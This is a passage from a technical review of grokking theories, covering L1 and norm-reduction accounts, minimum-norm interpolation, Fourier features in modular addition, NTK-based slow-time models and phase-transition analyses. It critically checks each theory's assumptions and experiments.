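additional steps after the fit, where $D$ is the distance from the early solution to the final one and $\delta$ is the required precision. They state that this many steps are both necessary and sufficient, but they can only be sufficient. Consider a weight that starts at 1 and that the data do not affect. An L1 penalty shrinks it by $\eta\lambda$ per step, so it reaches zero after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. For $\delta = 0.01$, the formula demands 100 times as many. The dependence on $1/(\eta\lambda)$ survives, and it agrees with their measurements.

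Their theorem for sparse teachers has a gap in its treatment of early training. It bounds the distance between the model and the least-squares solution by an expression whose denominator is zero whenever there are fewer samples than features. With more samples than features and no noise, the least-squares solution is already the teacher, so the model has nothing left to learn later. For late training, they prove that the model recovers the teacher, provided that the training inputs satisfy a standard condition from sparse recovery.

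Notsawo and colleagues also trained a network on addition modulo 97 with an L1 penalty instead of weight decay. The network generalized late, while the L2 norm of its weights increased. A falling L2 norm is therefore not a reliable sign that generalization is approaching, even when a penalty drives generalization.

### Norm reduction in a two-layer network

What does a smaller norm mean for learned features? Musat derives an answer for a two-layer network by assuming that the second layer is always the best one for the current first layer. Let $H$ be the matrix of hidden activations on the training set, with one row per example, $Y$ the matrix of labels, and $W_1$ the first-layer weights. With more hidden neurons than examples, the second layer can fit every label, and the first layer then follows gradient flow on

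$$R(W_1) = \lambda|W_1|^2 + \lambda\operatorname{Tr}\left(Y^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}Y\right).$$

The second term is the squared norm of the smallest second layer that fits the data. Suppose there are two training examples whose hidden vectors have length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. If the examples have the same label, the squared norm is $2/(1+c)$, which halves as the vectors turn from perpendicular to parallel. If they have different labels, it is $2/(1-c^2)$, which is smallest when the vectors are perpendicular. Reducing the norm therefore pulls together examples with the same label and separates those with different labels. The effective theory of embeddings assumed such an attraction between sums with the same label, and here it continues after the training loss has reached zero.

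Musat simulated these dynamics on addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden neurons and 70% of the pairs for training. The training loss was zero throughout by construction. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000 steps, or a time of about $2/\lambda$. The embeddings also developed the circular structure known from trained networks.

The simulation supports the idea that norm reduction can build useful features, but its assumption that the second layer stays at its optimum is hard to justify. Second-layer weights that do not affect the training outputs shrink only at the rate $\lambda$, like the first layer. In a real network, the second layer would therefore stay at its optimum only if it started there or trained faster than the first. Musat also measured ordinary training runs and found that the updates aligned best with the direction of steepest norm reduction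 during late generalization.

### Why a smaller norm should help

Weight size alone cannot explain generalization. Lyu and colleagues point out that shrinking all the weights of a homogeneous classifier by the same factor does not change its predictions. Comparing norms is informative only between networks that fit the same labels with the same margin, or the same numerical targets. Even then, what matters is which functions the network can represent with a small norm.

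Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, show how much can depend on this. They study linear regression with Gaussian features and compare solutions that minimize different norms. In their zero-one theorem, the labels contain no noise, the dimension ratio $\gamma$ goes to infinity, and the teacher has about $k = n/(2\ln\gamma)$ non-zero weights, each 1 or −1. The norm is a mixture. It splits the weight vector $b$ into two parts, $s$ and $q$, in the cheapest possible way:

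$$N_\kappa(b) = \min_{s+q=b}\left(\sum_j|s_j| + \frac{d}{\kappa\sqrt{\pi\ln\gamma}}\,\max_j|q_j|\right).$$

Two very different solutions are candidates for the smallest norm. The teacher itself fits the data and has norm $k$. The other solution is dense, with all $d$ weights nearly the same tiny size, about $\sqrt{\pi kn/2}\,/d$, and signs that align each feature with the labels. Inserting this size into the second term gives a norm of $k/\kappa$. The teacher therefore has the smaller norm when $\kappa < 1$, and the dense solution does when $\kappa > 1$.

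Kur and colleagues prove that the test error jumps at $\kappa = 1$. Below this value, the minimum-norm solution recovers the teacher exactly. Above it, the test error equals that of a model that always predicts zero, because the dense weights are too small to contribute anything to predictions on new data. The training error tends to zero on both sides, so a slight change in the norm being minimized can determine whether a solution that fits the training data also generalizes.

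This is a strong result about fitting and generalizing, but it does not describe change over training time. Changing $\kappa$ changes the problem, whereas in grokking the penalty stays fixed while the weights change. The norm and the sparsity of the teacher are also chosen so that the two solutions are nearly tied.

### How much improvement remains near a perfect fit

Kur and colleagues also ask how much the test error changes as the penalty weakens and the training error approaches zero. They study norms of the form $(\sum_j|b_j|^r)^{1/r}$, where $r = 1$ is the L1 norm and $r = 2$ the L2 norm, with the numbers of samples and features growing in proportion. Their measure is the slope

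$$S_r = \frac{\text{change in test error}}{\text{change in training error}}$$

at the moment when the fit becomes exact. A large positive value means that the last small reduction in training error brings a large gain on test data.

When the teacher is sparse and there are few samples relative to features, $S_r$ is positive for norms strictly between L1 and L2. It grows as the norm becomes more like L1 and as the teacher becomes sparser. This holds with or without label noise. With the L1 norm and noise-free labels, the slope is infinite if the number of samples is exactly at the threshold for recovering the teacher and the teacher has very few weights close to zero.

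Other combinations give no gain or even a loss:

| Norm | Teacher and labels | Effect of the final approach to an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| Between L1 and L2 | sparse enough, with or without noise | test error falls |
| L1 | sparse, noisy | test error rises |
| L2 | noise-free | no first-order change |
| L2 | noisy | test error rises |
| L1 up to, but not including, L2 | Gaussian, with no sparse structure | test error rises |

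The L2 rows do not contradict the ridge theorem of Xu and colleagues. In their model, the late improvement comes from the decay of random starting weights, which play no part in a comparison of final solutions. The table does, however, rule out a general link between small norms and good generalization, so the norm-reduction account cannot rely on one. The gain from a small norm depends on how well the norm matches the structure of the target, as the reversed experiment of Lyu and colleagues already suggested.

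Kur and colleagues found the predicted order in diagonal linear networks trained without weight decay. Gains near the end of the fit were larger with small starting weights, which favour L1-like solutions, and with sparser teachers. In a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the gains were larger at smaller output scales. Kumar and colleagues had found that smaller output scales shorten the delay, so a larger late gain can come with a shorter delay.

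Kur and colleagues describe the transformer result as only qualitatively consistent with their theory. In linear regression, sparsity refers to the given input features, but for modular arithmetic one would first have to know in which features the target is sparse.

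## Feature-learning theories of modular addition

In modular addition, the target is sparse in waves that run around the circle of numbers from 0 to $p-1$. A full theory of grokking on this task would explain why a network first fits its training pairs without these waves, what makes it find them later, and how long that takes. The theories that follow gradient training each cover part of this. (Statistical physicists have also given the task a Bayesian treatment.)

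### Waves on the number circle

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo $p = 23$ and found that each neuron settled on a single frequency $k$. A neuron's weights for the inputs $a$ and $b$ follow the waves $\cos(\omega a + \varphi)$ and $\cos(\omega b + \varphi)$, where $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ and the phase $\varphi$ sets where the wave peaks. Its output weight for each possible answer $c$ follows $\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi)$.

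If the neuron squares its input, it contributes the following to the score of $c$, up to a constant:

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos\omega(a+b-c) + 2\cos(\omega c+2\varphi) + \cos(\omega(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket peaks at the correct answer regardless of the phase. The other two terms cancel when many neurons with evenly spread phases share a frequency. For $p = 23$ and two different inputs, adding all the frequencies gives the correct answer a score of 10.5, the answers $2a$ and $2b$ a score of 4.75, and every other answer a score of −1, in arbitrary units. The network of He and colleagues used ReLU activations, but it kept perfect accuracy when they replaced ReLU with squaring after training.

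Waves can therefore represent modular addition, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that this does not guarantee that a trained network will use them. It objects to an earlier analysis that assumes the Fourier basis, the set of all these waves.

### Why a lazy network fails on unseen pairs

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues explain the early failure by studying two-layer networks with squared activations on two versions of the task. In the regression version, the input is one of $p^3$ triples $(a,b,c)$, and the output should be $p$ if $a+b=c$ modulo $p$ and 0 otherwise. In the classification version, the network picks an answer for each of the $p^2$ pairs $(a,b)$.

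The argument uses a symmetry. Each number is an arbitrary symbol and the starting weights are random, so renaming the numbers makes no difference to training. On average, the network therefore learns the addition table exactly as well as any table made by independently renaming the first inputs, the second inputs and the answers.

This severely limits a lazy network. Its prediction is a weighted sum of $n$ fixed functions, one for each training example, and the labels determine only the weights. For given inputs, its predictions for all the renamed tables therefore lie in the same $n$-dimensional space. Once their common mean is subtracted, the renamed tables spread evenly over $(p-1)^3$ dimensions, so an $n$-dimensional space can capture, on average, at most a fraction $n/(p-1)^3$ of their squared length.

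Mohamadi and colleagues state the result without explicit constants. If the network is trained on fewer than some fixed fraction of all $p^3$ triples, its expected squared error is at least half that of always predicting zero. In the classification version, each pair counts as $p$ triples, so the network again needs a fixed fraction of the $p^2$ pairs.

The dimension count also limits how well a lazy network can generalize. If the network exactly fits a random half of the table for $p = 97$, it captures at most 52% of the target's variance. The training pairs already account for 50%, so the network does little more than memorize them, and its squared error on unseen pairs is at least about 97% of that of a constant guess.

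The bound is on squared error, though, while the original experiments measured accuracy. A network that scored the right answer only slightly higher than the others on every pair would have perfect accuracy but a large squared error. Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem.

They also prove that a lazy network can fit its training data if it is wide enough. Their regression runs use $2p^{2.25}$ triples and $4p$ neurons. For $p = 47$, that is about 11,600 triples and 188 neurons, while the theorem requires more than 80,000 neurons.

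The lower bound does not apply if the kernel depends on the labels. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) trained recursive feature machines, which repeatedly fit the data and use the result to update their features. These machines grokked modular arithmetic without a neural network or gradient descent.

### What small weights would achieve

To analyze the end of training, Mohamadi and colleagues consider networks that fit every training triple and whose largest weight $R$ is nearly as small as possible. If such a network has $h$ hidden neurons, its test loss is at most a constant times $R^6h^2p\,(\ln n)^3/n$.

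A network constructed from waves fits the whole table with $8p$ neurons and no weight above 1. The output is cubic in the weights, so a wider network with $m$ copies of each neuron needs weights only $m^{-1/3}$ times as large. This keeps $R^6h^2$ at or below $64p^2$ for any width. The test loss, relative to the loss of always predicting zero, is then of order $p^2(\ln n)^3/n$.

For classification, they bound the error rate with a margin argument. The margin is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up, measured after scaling the largest weight to 1. An earlier workshop version, *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, describes the resulting $p^{5/3}$ as the first bound strictly better than $p^2$. Without logarithms and constants, the sample sizes are:

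| Version | Possible examples | Lazy network needs | Small-weight network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | $p^3$ | $p^3$ | $p^2$ |
| Classification | $p^2$ | $p^2$ | $p^{5/3}$ |

The gap is meaningful only for very large $p$. If the unspecified constant in the regression bound is 1, the factor $(\ln n)^3$ makes the guarantee vacuous for $p = 97$, even with every triple in the training set. Under the same assumption, the guarantee becomes informative at $p \approx 30{,}000$. For classification at $p = 97$, the $2p^{5/3}$ training pairs used in the experiments are 44% of the table.

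The main step missing from Mohamadi and colleagues' argument is a proof that gradient descent reaches a solution with small weights. In their experiments, the largest weight did not grow with $p$ when they added a weak penalty on it, but a few weights did grow without the penalty. Their choice of norm comes from separate results linking AdamW to a limit on the largest weight, although their own experiments used gradient descent.

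The theory also does not give the length of the delay. Experiments also provide the evidence that the two halves of the argument describe consecutive stages of training. In a one-layer transformer trained with gradient descent, the NTK hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then changed drastically. Kumar and colleagues' transformer, trained with AdamW, departed from its linearized version much sooner.

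### How weight decay starts feature learning

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) explains what could push a network out of its lazy solution. It divides the training of a two-layer network with squared loss into three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning.

In the lazy stage, the hidden activations are random and hardly change. Let $F$ be the matrix of these activations on the training set, with one row per example, and $Y$ the matrix of labels, both with their averages subtracted. Training the output weights $V$ is then ridge regression, which ends at $V = (F^\top F+\lambda)^{-1}F^\top Y$. At that point, the hidden layer receives the signal

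$$G = (Y-FV)V^\top = \lambda\,(FF^\top+\lambda)^{-1}\,YY^\top F\,(F^\top F+\lambda)^{-1}.$$

Without weight decay, a perfect fit would make $G$ zero. Weight decay leaves a small error, and with it a signal. For wide networks with random features, Tian replaces both inverse matrices by constants, which leaves $G$ proportional to $\lambda YY^\top F$. (Both replacements cannot be accurate unless the network has about as many neurons as examples. In a much wider network the one for $FF^\top$ is enough, and the result changes only by a constant factor.)

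Weight decay $\lambda$ thus acts as the learning rate of the hidden layer, and the time to learn features scales as $1/\lambda$. In Tian's runs on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the addition table grokked with $\lambda = 0.0002$ but not with $\lambda = 0$.

### An energy whose maxima are waves

In the signal $YY^\top F$, the part for each neuron depends only on that neuron's own activations. Each neuron therefore learns independently in the second stage. Tian shows that its weights $w$ follow the steepest ascent of an energy,

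$$E(w) = \tfrac12\left|Y^\top\sigma(Xw)\right|^2 = \tfrac12\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)\Big)^2,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of inputs, $\sigma_i$ is the neuron's activation on example $i$ and $\bar\sigma$ is its average activation. A neuron has high energy if it responds more strongly to some answers than to others.

On the full addition table, the maxima follow from a short calculation. Let the neuron compute $(u_a+v_b)^2$. Each number occurs exactly once as $a$ and once as $b$ among the pairs with a given answer, so the terms $u_a^2$ and $v_b^2$ add the same amount to every answer. Only the cross term $2u_av_b$ distinguishes between answers. Its sum over all pairs with $a+b=c$ is a convolution, which the Fourier transform turns into a product:

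$$E \propto \sum_{k\neq0}|\hat u_k|^2\,|\hat v_k|^2,$$

where $\hat u_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the amounts of frequency $k$ in the two sets of weights. For weights of fixed total length, splitting them evenly between two frequencies halves the energy. Every single frequency is therefore a separate maximum. A linear neuron has no cross term, so its energy is zero whatever its weights.

This partly answers the objection in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, because the waves arise from the data and the training rule. But the energy would grow without limit if the weights did, so Tian assumes their length is fixed and justifies this by weight decay.

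When training uses only part of the table, the maxima remain if the number of training pairs exceeds a constant times $p\ln p$. For $p = 127$, $p\ln p$ is 615 pairs, or 4% of the table. The constant seems to be much larger than 1, because the outcome still depended on the learning rate in Tian's runs with 3,225 pairs, or 20%. With Adam, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 produced waves, while 0.005 produced memorizing features with much higher energy. Maximizing the energy therefore doesn't always favour generalization. The smallest training fraction that allowed generalization did fall roughly as $\ln p/p$ across values of $p$.

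The figure $p\ln p$ is far below the $p^{5/3}$ of Mohamadi and colleagues, but it guarantees only that wave features remain available as maxima, whereas $p^{5/3}$ comes from a bound on the error rate. To answer every pair, the network also needs enough different waves. Tian's proof, which requires complex-valued weights, shows that $2p-2$ neurons can reproduce the whole table. Memorizing one pair per neuron would take $p^2$ neurons.

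The third stage helps supply the variety. Neurons with similar activations push each other apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the remaining error has maxima only at the missing ones.

### Feature learning without weight decay

Tian stresses that weight decay is sufficient for feature learning but not necessary. If the output weights start near zero, the hidden layer receives the same signal as above before the network has fitted anything. The signal is $tYY^\top F$, where $t$ is the training time. In the experiments, starting the output weights at exactly zero sped up feature learning, by up to ten times in deeper networks with little data.

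The early signal weakens Tian's own statement that memorization must come before feature learning. The output layer has to learn something first, but it doesn't have to fit the training set. Tian also cites Kumar and colleagues for the claim that a larger output scale speeds up grokking, but they found that it lengthened the delay.

The signal could help explain the million-step run by Power and colleagues, which used no weight decay. Their cross-entropy loss never reaches exactly zero, so some gradient always remains. The theory doesn't predict how long the transitions between its stages take, so it can't be used to test this idea.

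### Competition between frequencies

He and colleagues follow the choice of frequency in more detail. They train on the full table from very small weights. Let $A$ and $B$ be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's input and output weights. While the weights are small, each frequency evolves on its own:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 2pAB\cos D, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = pA^2\cos D,$$

where $D$ is the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. Training drives $D$ to zero, and growth is fastest once the phases match.

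Small initial differences between frequencies then become decisive. For matched phases and $A = \sqrt2B$, the solution is $B(t) = B_0/(1-2pB_0t)$. A frequency that starts 11% stronger than another is twelve times as strong as the other by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

These proofs assume training on the full table, so there are no unseen pairs and no delay in generalization to derive. He et al. describe grokking from a separate run, which used AdamW on 75% of the table for $p = 23$. Training accuracy peaked at around step 1,000, while each neuron still contained a mixture of frequencies. The test loss then fell sharply as the strongest frequency kept growing and weight decay removed the others. The total weight norm rose during this period. Weight decay dominated only from about step 10,000, as test accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

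### What weight decay leaves unfitted

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues give a time scale in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. Like Tian, they start from the error that weight decay leaves behind, but track its effect on the NTK.

Let $f$ be the list of all outputs on the training set, $y$ the targets and $r = f-y$ the residual error. The loss is $\frac12|r|^2+\frac\lambda2|\theta|^2$, where $\theta$ contains all the weights. (If the loss averages over examples and outputs, the NTK and the coupling below absorb the constant.) With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs and $K = JJ^\top$ for the NTK, gradient flow gives

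$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -J^\top r-\lambda\theta, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = -Kr-\lambda J\theta.$$

The last term becomes simple if the network is homogeneous, like those of Lyu and colleagues. Differentiating $f(c\theta) = c^hf(\theta)$ at $c = 1$ gives $J\theta = hf = h(r+y)$, and therefore

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -(K+h\lambda)r-h\lambda y.$$

While the NTK stays fixed, each of its eigendirections evolves separately. In a direction with eigenvalue $\nu_i$, the error settles at

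$$r_i = -\frac{h\lambda}{\nu_i+h\lambda}\,y_i.$$

Training leaves a larger share of the target unfitted in weaker directions. For a two-layer network without biases, $h = 2$, so with $\lambda = 0.0001$ training leaves 0.02% of the target unfitted in a direction with eigenvalue 1, but half of it in a direction with eigenvalue 0.0002. Training accuracy can still be perfect if the strong directions are enough to give the correct answer the largest output on every training example.

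### How the residual strengthens the NTK

The earlier example $f = uvx$ shows how this error changes the NTK. For the training input $x = 1$, the NTK is $K = u^2+v^2$, and gradient flow with weight decay gives

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = -4uv\,r-2\lambda K.$$

If the output is positive but too small, $r$ is negative and the first term makes the NTK grow. The second term, which comes from weight decay, shrinks it.

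Pracher and colleagues assume that the same competition takes place along a single wave in a two-layer ReLU network. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the NTK in the direction of the wave, $r$ the residual in that direction and $y>0$ the target. (They write $\Lambda$ for $\nu$.) The coupled equations are

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -(\nu+2\lambda)r-2\lambda y, \qquad \frac{d\nu}{dt} = -ar-2\lambda\nu.$$

The coupling $a$ measures how strongly the residual changes the NTK. In the example it is $4uv$, and in general it is an average of third-order products of derivatives. The theory assumes that $a$ is positive and constant.

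Setting both rates to zero gives $r = -2\lambda\nu/a$ and $\nu(\nu+2\lambda) = ay$. The only equilibrium with $\nu\ge0$ is therefore

$$\nu_* = -\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+ay}.$$

The fixed point is stable because the linearized equations have a negative trace, $-(\nu_*+4\lambda)$, and a positive determinant, $4\lambda(\nu_*+\lambda)$. In a direction that the target doesn't contain, $y = 0$ and weight decay drives the NTK strength to zero. In the directions that the target does contain, weight decay leaves a residual error that keeps the NTK strength from decaying to zero.

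### The slow time

If the residual adjusts much faster than the NTK, it stays close to $-2\lambda y/(\nu+2\lambda)$. Inserting this into the second equation leaves

$$\frac{d\nu}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\nu+2\lambda}-\nu\right).$$

Everything now happens at a speed proportional to $\lambda$, so each training step advances a slow clock by $\eta\lambda$. For weak decay, $\nu^2$ simply relaxes towards $ay$, and the number of steps from a starting strength $\nu_0$ to a required strength $\nu_g$ is

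$$s \approx \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{ay-\nu_0^2}{ay-\nu_g^2}.$$

With $ay = 1$, $\nu_0 = 0.2$, $\nu_g = 0.8$ and $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, this takes about 2,450 steps. Raising $\nu_g$ to 0.99 increases it to 9,700, because growth slows near the equilibrium. The ridge regression of Xu and colleagues has the same $1/(\eta\lambda)$ timing, so this timing is not evidence of feature learning.

The weak point is the step from $\nu$ to generalization. Once the network fits the training set well, $\nu$ is normally already much larger than $2\lambda$, so the wave is almost fully present in the training outputs. Only the outputs on unseen pairs still have to change, and the equations don't include those pairs. Pracher and colleagues assume that the network generalizes when $\nu$ crosses the threshold $\nu_g$. They justify this by noting that predictions on unseen pairs can flip abruptly while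 the NTK changes smoothly.

### Boundaries in the plane of learning rate and weight decay

Four conditions determine whether a network groks within $T$ steps. The first is that $\nu$ must reach the threshold in time, which requires a learning rate of at least

$$\eta_* = \frac{1}{2\lambda T}\int_{\nu_0}^{\nu_g}\frac{\nu+2\lambda}{ay-\nu^2-2\lambda\nu}\,d\nu.$$

For weak decay this is proportional to $1/\lambda$. Below the boundary, the network has memorized its training data but has not had time to generalize.

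The threshold must also lie below the equilibrium, which limits the weight decay to

$$\lambda < \frac{ay-\nu_g^2}{2\nu_g}.$$

Close to this limit, the required learning rate grows without bound, though only logarithmically.

The network must still fit its training data. If a typical training direction has NTK strength $\nu_{\text{fit}}$ and the output must reproduce at least a fraction $g$ of the target, then $\lambda$ can be at most $\nu_{\text{fit}}(1-g)/(2g)$. Gradient descent must also be stable, which requires $\eta < 2/(\nu_{\max}+2\lambda)$ for a fixed NTK with largest eigenvalue $\nu_{\max}$.

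### The two grids

Pracher and colleagues tested these boundaries on addition modulo 23. They trained 7,560 networks, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay values. Each network had 256 hidden neurons, started from the same weights, and trained for 24,000 updates. The resulting map had a region of memorization at small $\eta\lambda$, a band of grokking, and failure at strong decay or large learning rates.

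The theory supplied the shapes of the boundary curves, and the data supplied nearly all of their positions:

| Curve | Values taken from the grid |
|---|---|
| Boundary between memorization and grokking | four, fitted to 53 boundary points |
| Simple $1/\lambda$ law for the same boundary | one, fitted to 34 boundary points |
| Weight decay beyond which $\nu$ cannot reach the threshold | none directly; follows from the first fit |
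| Weight decay beyond which the network cannot fit its data | its position |
| Learning rate beyond which training is unstable | its position |

Even the third curve is hardly an independent prediction, because it is at $\lambda = 0.0007$, the upper end of the range used for the first fit.

The simple law fits the measured boundary well, with $\eta\lambda T \approx 2.6$. At low weight decay, the measured boundary falls slightly faster than $1/\lambda$, with a slope of −1.17 on logarithmic axes. The full curve has a slope of −0.90 there, so its extra terms make the agreement worse.

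The fitted values also make little sense taken literally. The NTK strength would start at 0.9282 and cross the threshold at 0.9285, so a rise of 0.03% would separate memorization from generalization. The fit then needs an extra factor of 25 to stretch the time. Both strengths are also far above 0.106, the largest eigenvalue implied by the stability boundary, which no direction's strength can exceed. Pracher and colleagues call their values effective coordinates and say that the fit does not measure how much the NTK grows.

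The timing of individual runs is a more direct test, because its slope is predicted without any fitting. Among networks that grokked, the time at which test accuracy first reached 10% was proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. But a network could pass 10% by learning only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. The training set contains all pairs with certain differences $a-b$, and 115 of the 161 test pairs are training pairs with the two numbers swapped, so such a network would score 71%.

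The transformer grid avoids this problem by setting the threshold at 80% test accuracy. It covers 42 learning rates and 45 values of weight decay, with 60,000 updates per run. The boundary between memorization and grokking again followed $1/\lambda$, with one fitted constant, and the median network reached the threshold at $\eta\lambda s = 0.92$, where $s$ is the number of updates. This is the better evidence for the slow clock, although the derivation doesn't cover transformers, which are not homogeneous.

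In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, an independent sweep of 384 configurations, Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on modular arithmetic and fitted a grokking time proportional to $\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64}$. This dependence is weaker than under the slow-clock law, where both exponents are −1.

### The assumptions and a direct intervention

The derivation requires squared loss, full-batch gradient descent and weight decay included in the loss. Homogeneity excludes biases, normalization layers and standard attention. The reduction to one wave also assumes that the wave is nearly an eigendirection of the NTK and that other waves hardly affect it, although a network needs many waves to add correctly.

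Constant coupling is the most doubtful assumption for a feature that has to grow from near zero. In the example $f = uvx$, the coupling $4uv$ is proportional to the output, so it is close to zero at first and grows with the feature. Pracher and colleagues assume only that the coupling is constant after the fit, and show that weight decay does not change it quickly during that period.

Direct evidence supports the claim that the NTK continues to develop after the network fits its training data. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the NTK between groups of examples with the same answer had a wave pattern that became clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000. For much of that time, training accuracy had already levelled off.

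They also altered the NTK directly in an experiment on 40 pairs of networks with identical data and starting weights. One network in each pair received an extra penalty during the first 3,000 updates, which pulled its NTK towards that of a trained teacher network. These networks reached 50% test accuracy after 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The equations predict a shorter delay, since a larger $\nu_0$ shortens the path to the threshold. But the teacher had learned from a different half of the table, and its NTK reflects which answers lie close together on the waves. The penalty therefore gave the networks information about the task that was missing from their own training examples, which could shorten the delay even if the one-wave equations were wrong.

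## Grokking as a first-order phase transition

The theories so far follow a network's weights through training. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, instead study which weights a network is most likely to have after training long enough that its initial weights no longer matter. In their models, the most likely weights change abruptly as the amount of data increases, the noise falls or the network gets narrower. They identify this change with grokking.

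### Training as sampling

Rubin and colleagues add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. The weights $\theta$ then never settle. After long training, the probability of finding them at a particular value is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\theta|^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_\mu \big(f(x_\mu) - y_\mu\big)^2\right).$$

$\sigma^2$ is the noise level, and $s^2$, which can differ between layers, is larger when weight decay is weaker. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule. In that derivation, the first term is a prior belief that the weights are small, and the second is the evidence from labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The formula does not contain training time.

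Physicists summarize such a distribution with an order parameter. Rubin and colleagues use the overlap $\Phi = w\cdot w^*$ between one hidden neuron's input weights $w$ and the teacher's weights $w^*$, which have length 1. With $d$ inputs, the probability of an overlap $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-S(\Phi)}$, where $S$ grows in proportion to $d$. If $S/d$ is 0.1 lower at one minimum than at another, the lower minimum is about three million times as probable at $d = 150$. A neuron is therefore almost always near the lowest minimum.

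In a first-order transition, the typical overlap jumps when a second, separate minimum becomes as low as the first. The transition that Žunkovič and Ilievski found in their classifiers is second-order, meaning that the minimum itself moves away gradually.

### The adaptive-kernel equations

The student is $f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$ with $N$ hidden neurons and activation function $\phi$. Its output weights $a_i$ have prior variance $\sigma_a^2/N$. Rubin and colleagues average over the output weights in a limit where each neuron contributes little. The neurons then become independent draws from one distribution, $e^{-S(w)}$, with

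$$S(w) = \frac{d|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N\sigma^4}\Big(\sum_\mu r_\mu\,\phi(w\cdot x_\mu)\Big)^2.$$

The error $r_\mu$ is the label minus the average prediction for training example $\mu$. The first term penalizes large weights, with $\sigma_w^2$ setting their prior size. The second term favours neurons whose activations correlate with the error. This term has the same form as Tian's energy, with the error in place of the labels.

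Two more equations determine the error. The neurons' average activations define a kernel $Q$, and the kernel determines how much of the labels $y$ the network leaves unexplained:

$$Q_{\mu\nu} = \sigma_a^2\,\big\langle \phi(w\cdot x_\mu)\,\phi(w\cdot x_\nu)\big\rangle, \qquad r = \sigma^2\,(Q+\sigma^2)^{-1}y.$$

The weight distribution thus depends on the error, which depends on the kernel, which in turn depends on the weight distribution. Rubin and colleagues look for a solution that satisfies all three equations. In an infinitely wide network with fixed $\sigma_a^2$, the second term of $S$ vanishes and the kernel stays fixed, as in lazy training.

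### How a second minimum appears

The first teacher is a cubic function of one direction, $y = z + \epsilon(z^3 - 3z)$ with $z = w^*\cdot x$ and $\epsilon = -0.3$. The student uses the error function erf as its activation. Before the transition, the student's error has the same form as the teacher, $bz + c(z^3-3z)$, so two numbers describe it. Rubin and colleagues also replace the sum over training examples by an average over all possible inputs. The result is

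$$\frac{S(\Phi)}{d} = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{D}\left(b - \frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{D}\right)^2, \qquad D = 1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2\Phi^2,$$

where all the settings of the experiment that strengthen or weaken the pull of the error combine into

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN}.$$

More samples $n$ raise $u$, while more noise or more neurons lower it. Rubin and colleagues find that the transition occurs at $u \approx 30.2$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 0.5$ and the cubic part still unlearned ($c = -0.3$), solving the equations gives $b \approx 0.36$ at $u = 20$ and $b \approx 0.29$ at $u = 30.2$. The function $S/d$ then has these values:

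| Overlap $\Phi$ | $u = 20$ | $u = 30.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.7 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | 0.179 | 0.052 |

At $u = 20$, the only minimum is at zero. At $u = 30.2$, there is a second minimum near 0.7, almost as low as the first, and by symmetry a third near −0.7. (Rubin and colleagues put them at roughly ±1.) The cubic error creates these minima because it adds to the pull only on neurons that already have a large overlap. The sign of $\epsilon$ matters because erf flattens for large inputs, so it suits a teacher with a negative cubic part. With $\epsilon = +0.3$, the linear and cubic errors would act in opposite directions, and there would be no second minimum at these values.

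### No neurons, some neurons, all neurons

| Phase | Neurons aligned with the teacher | Name used by Rubin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | none | Gaussian feature learning |
| Mixed phase | some | first Gaussian mixture phase |
| After the mixed phase | all | second Gaussian mixture phase |

The network already learns features before the transition. Near $u = 30.2$, the overlaps are still centred on zero, but their variance is about six times its prior value. This adaptation reduces the linear error $b$ to 0.29, compared with 0.71 for a fixed kernel.

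The mixed phase exists because neurons that align with the teacher reduce the error, which weakens the pull on the others. If every neuron aligned at once, the remaining error would be too small to keep them aligned. So only enough neurons align to keep the minima equally deep. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour in a closed container, where each droplet that forms relieves some of the pressure. Each neuron's overlap jumps when it aligns, but the share of aligned neurons grows gradually, so the network's average output does not jump.

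### Two hundred networks and a cubic teacher

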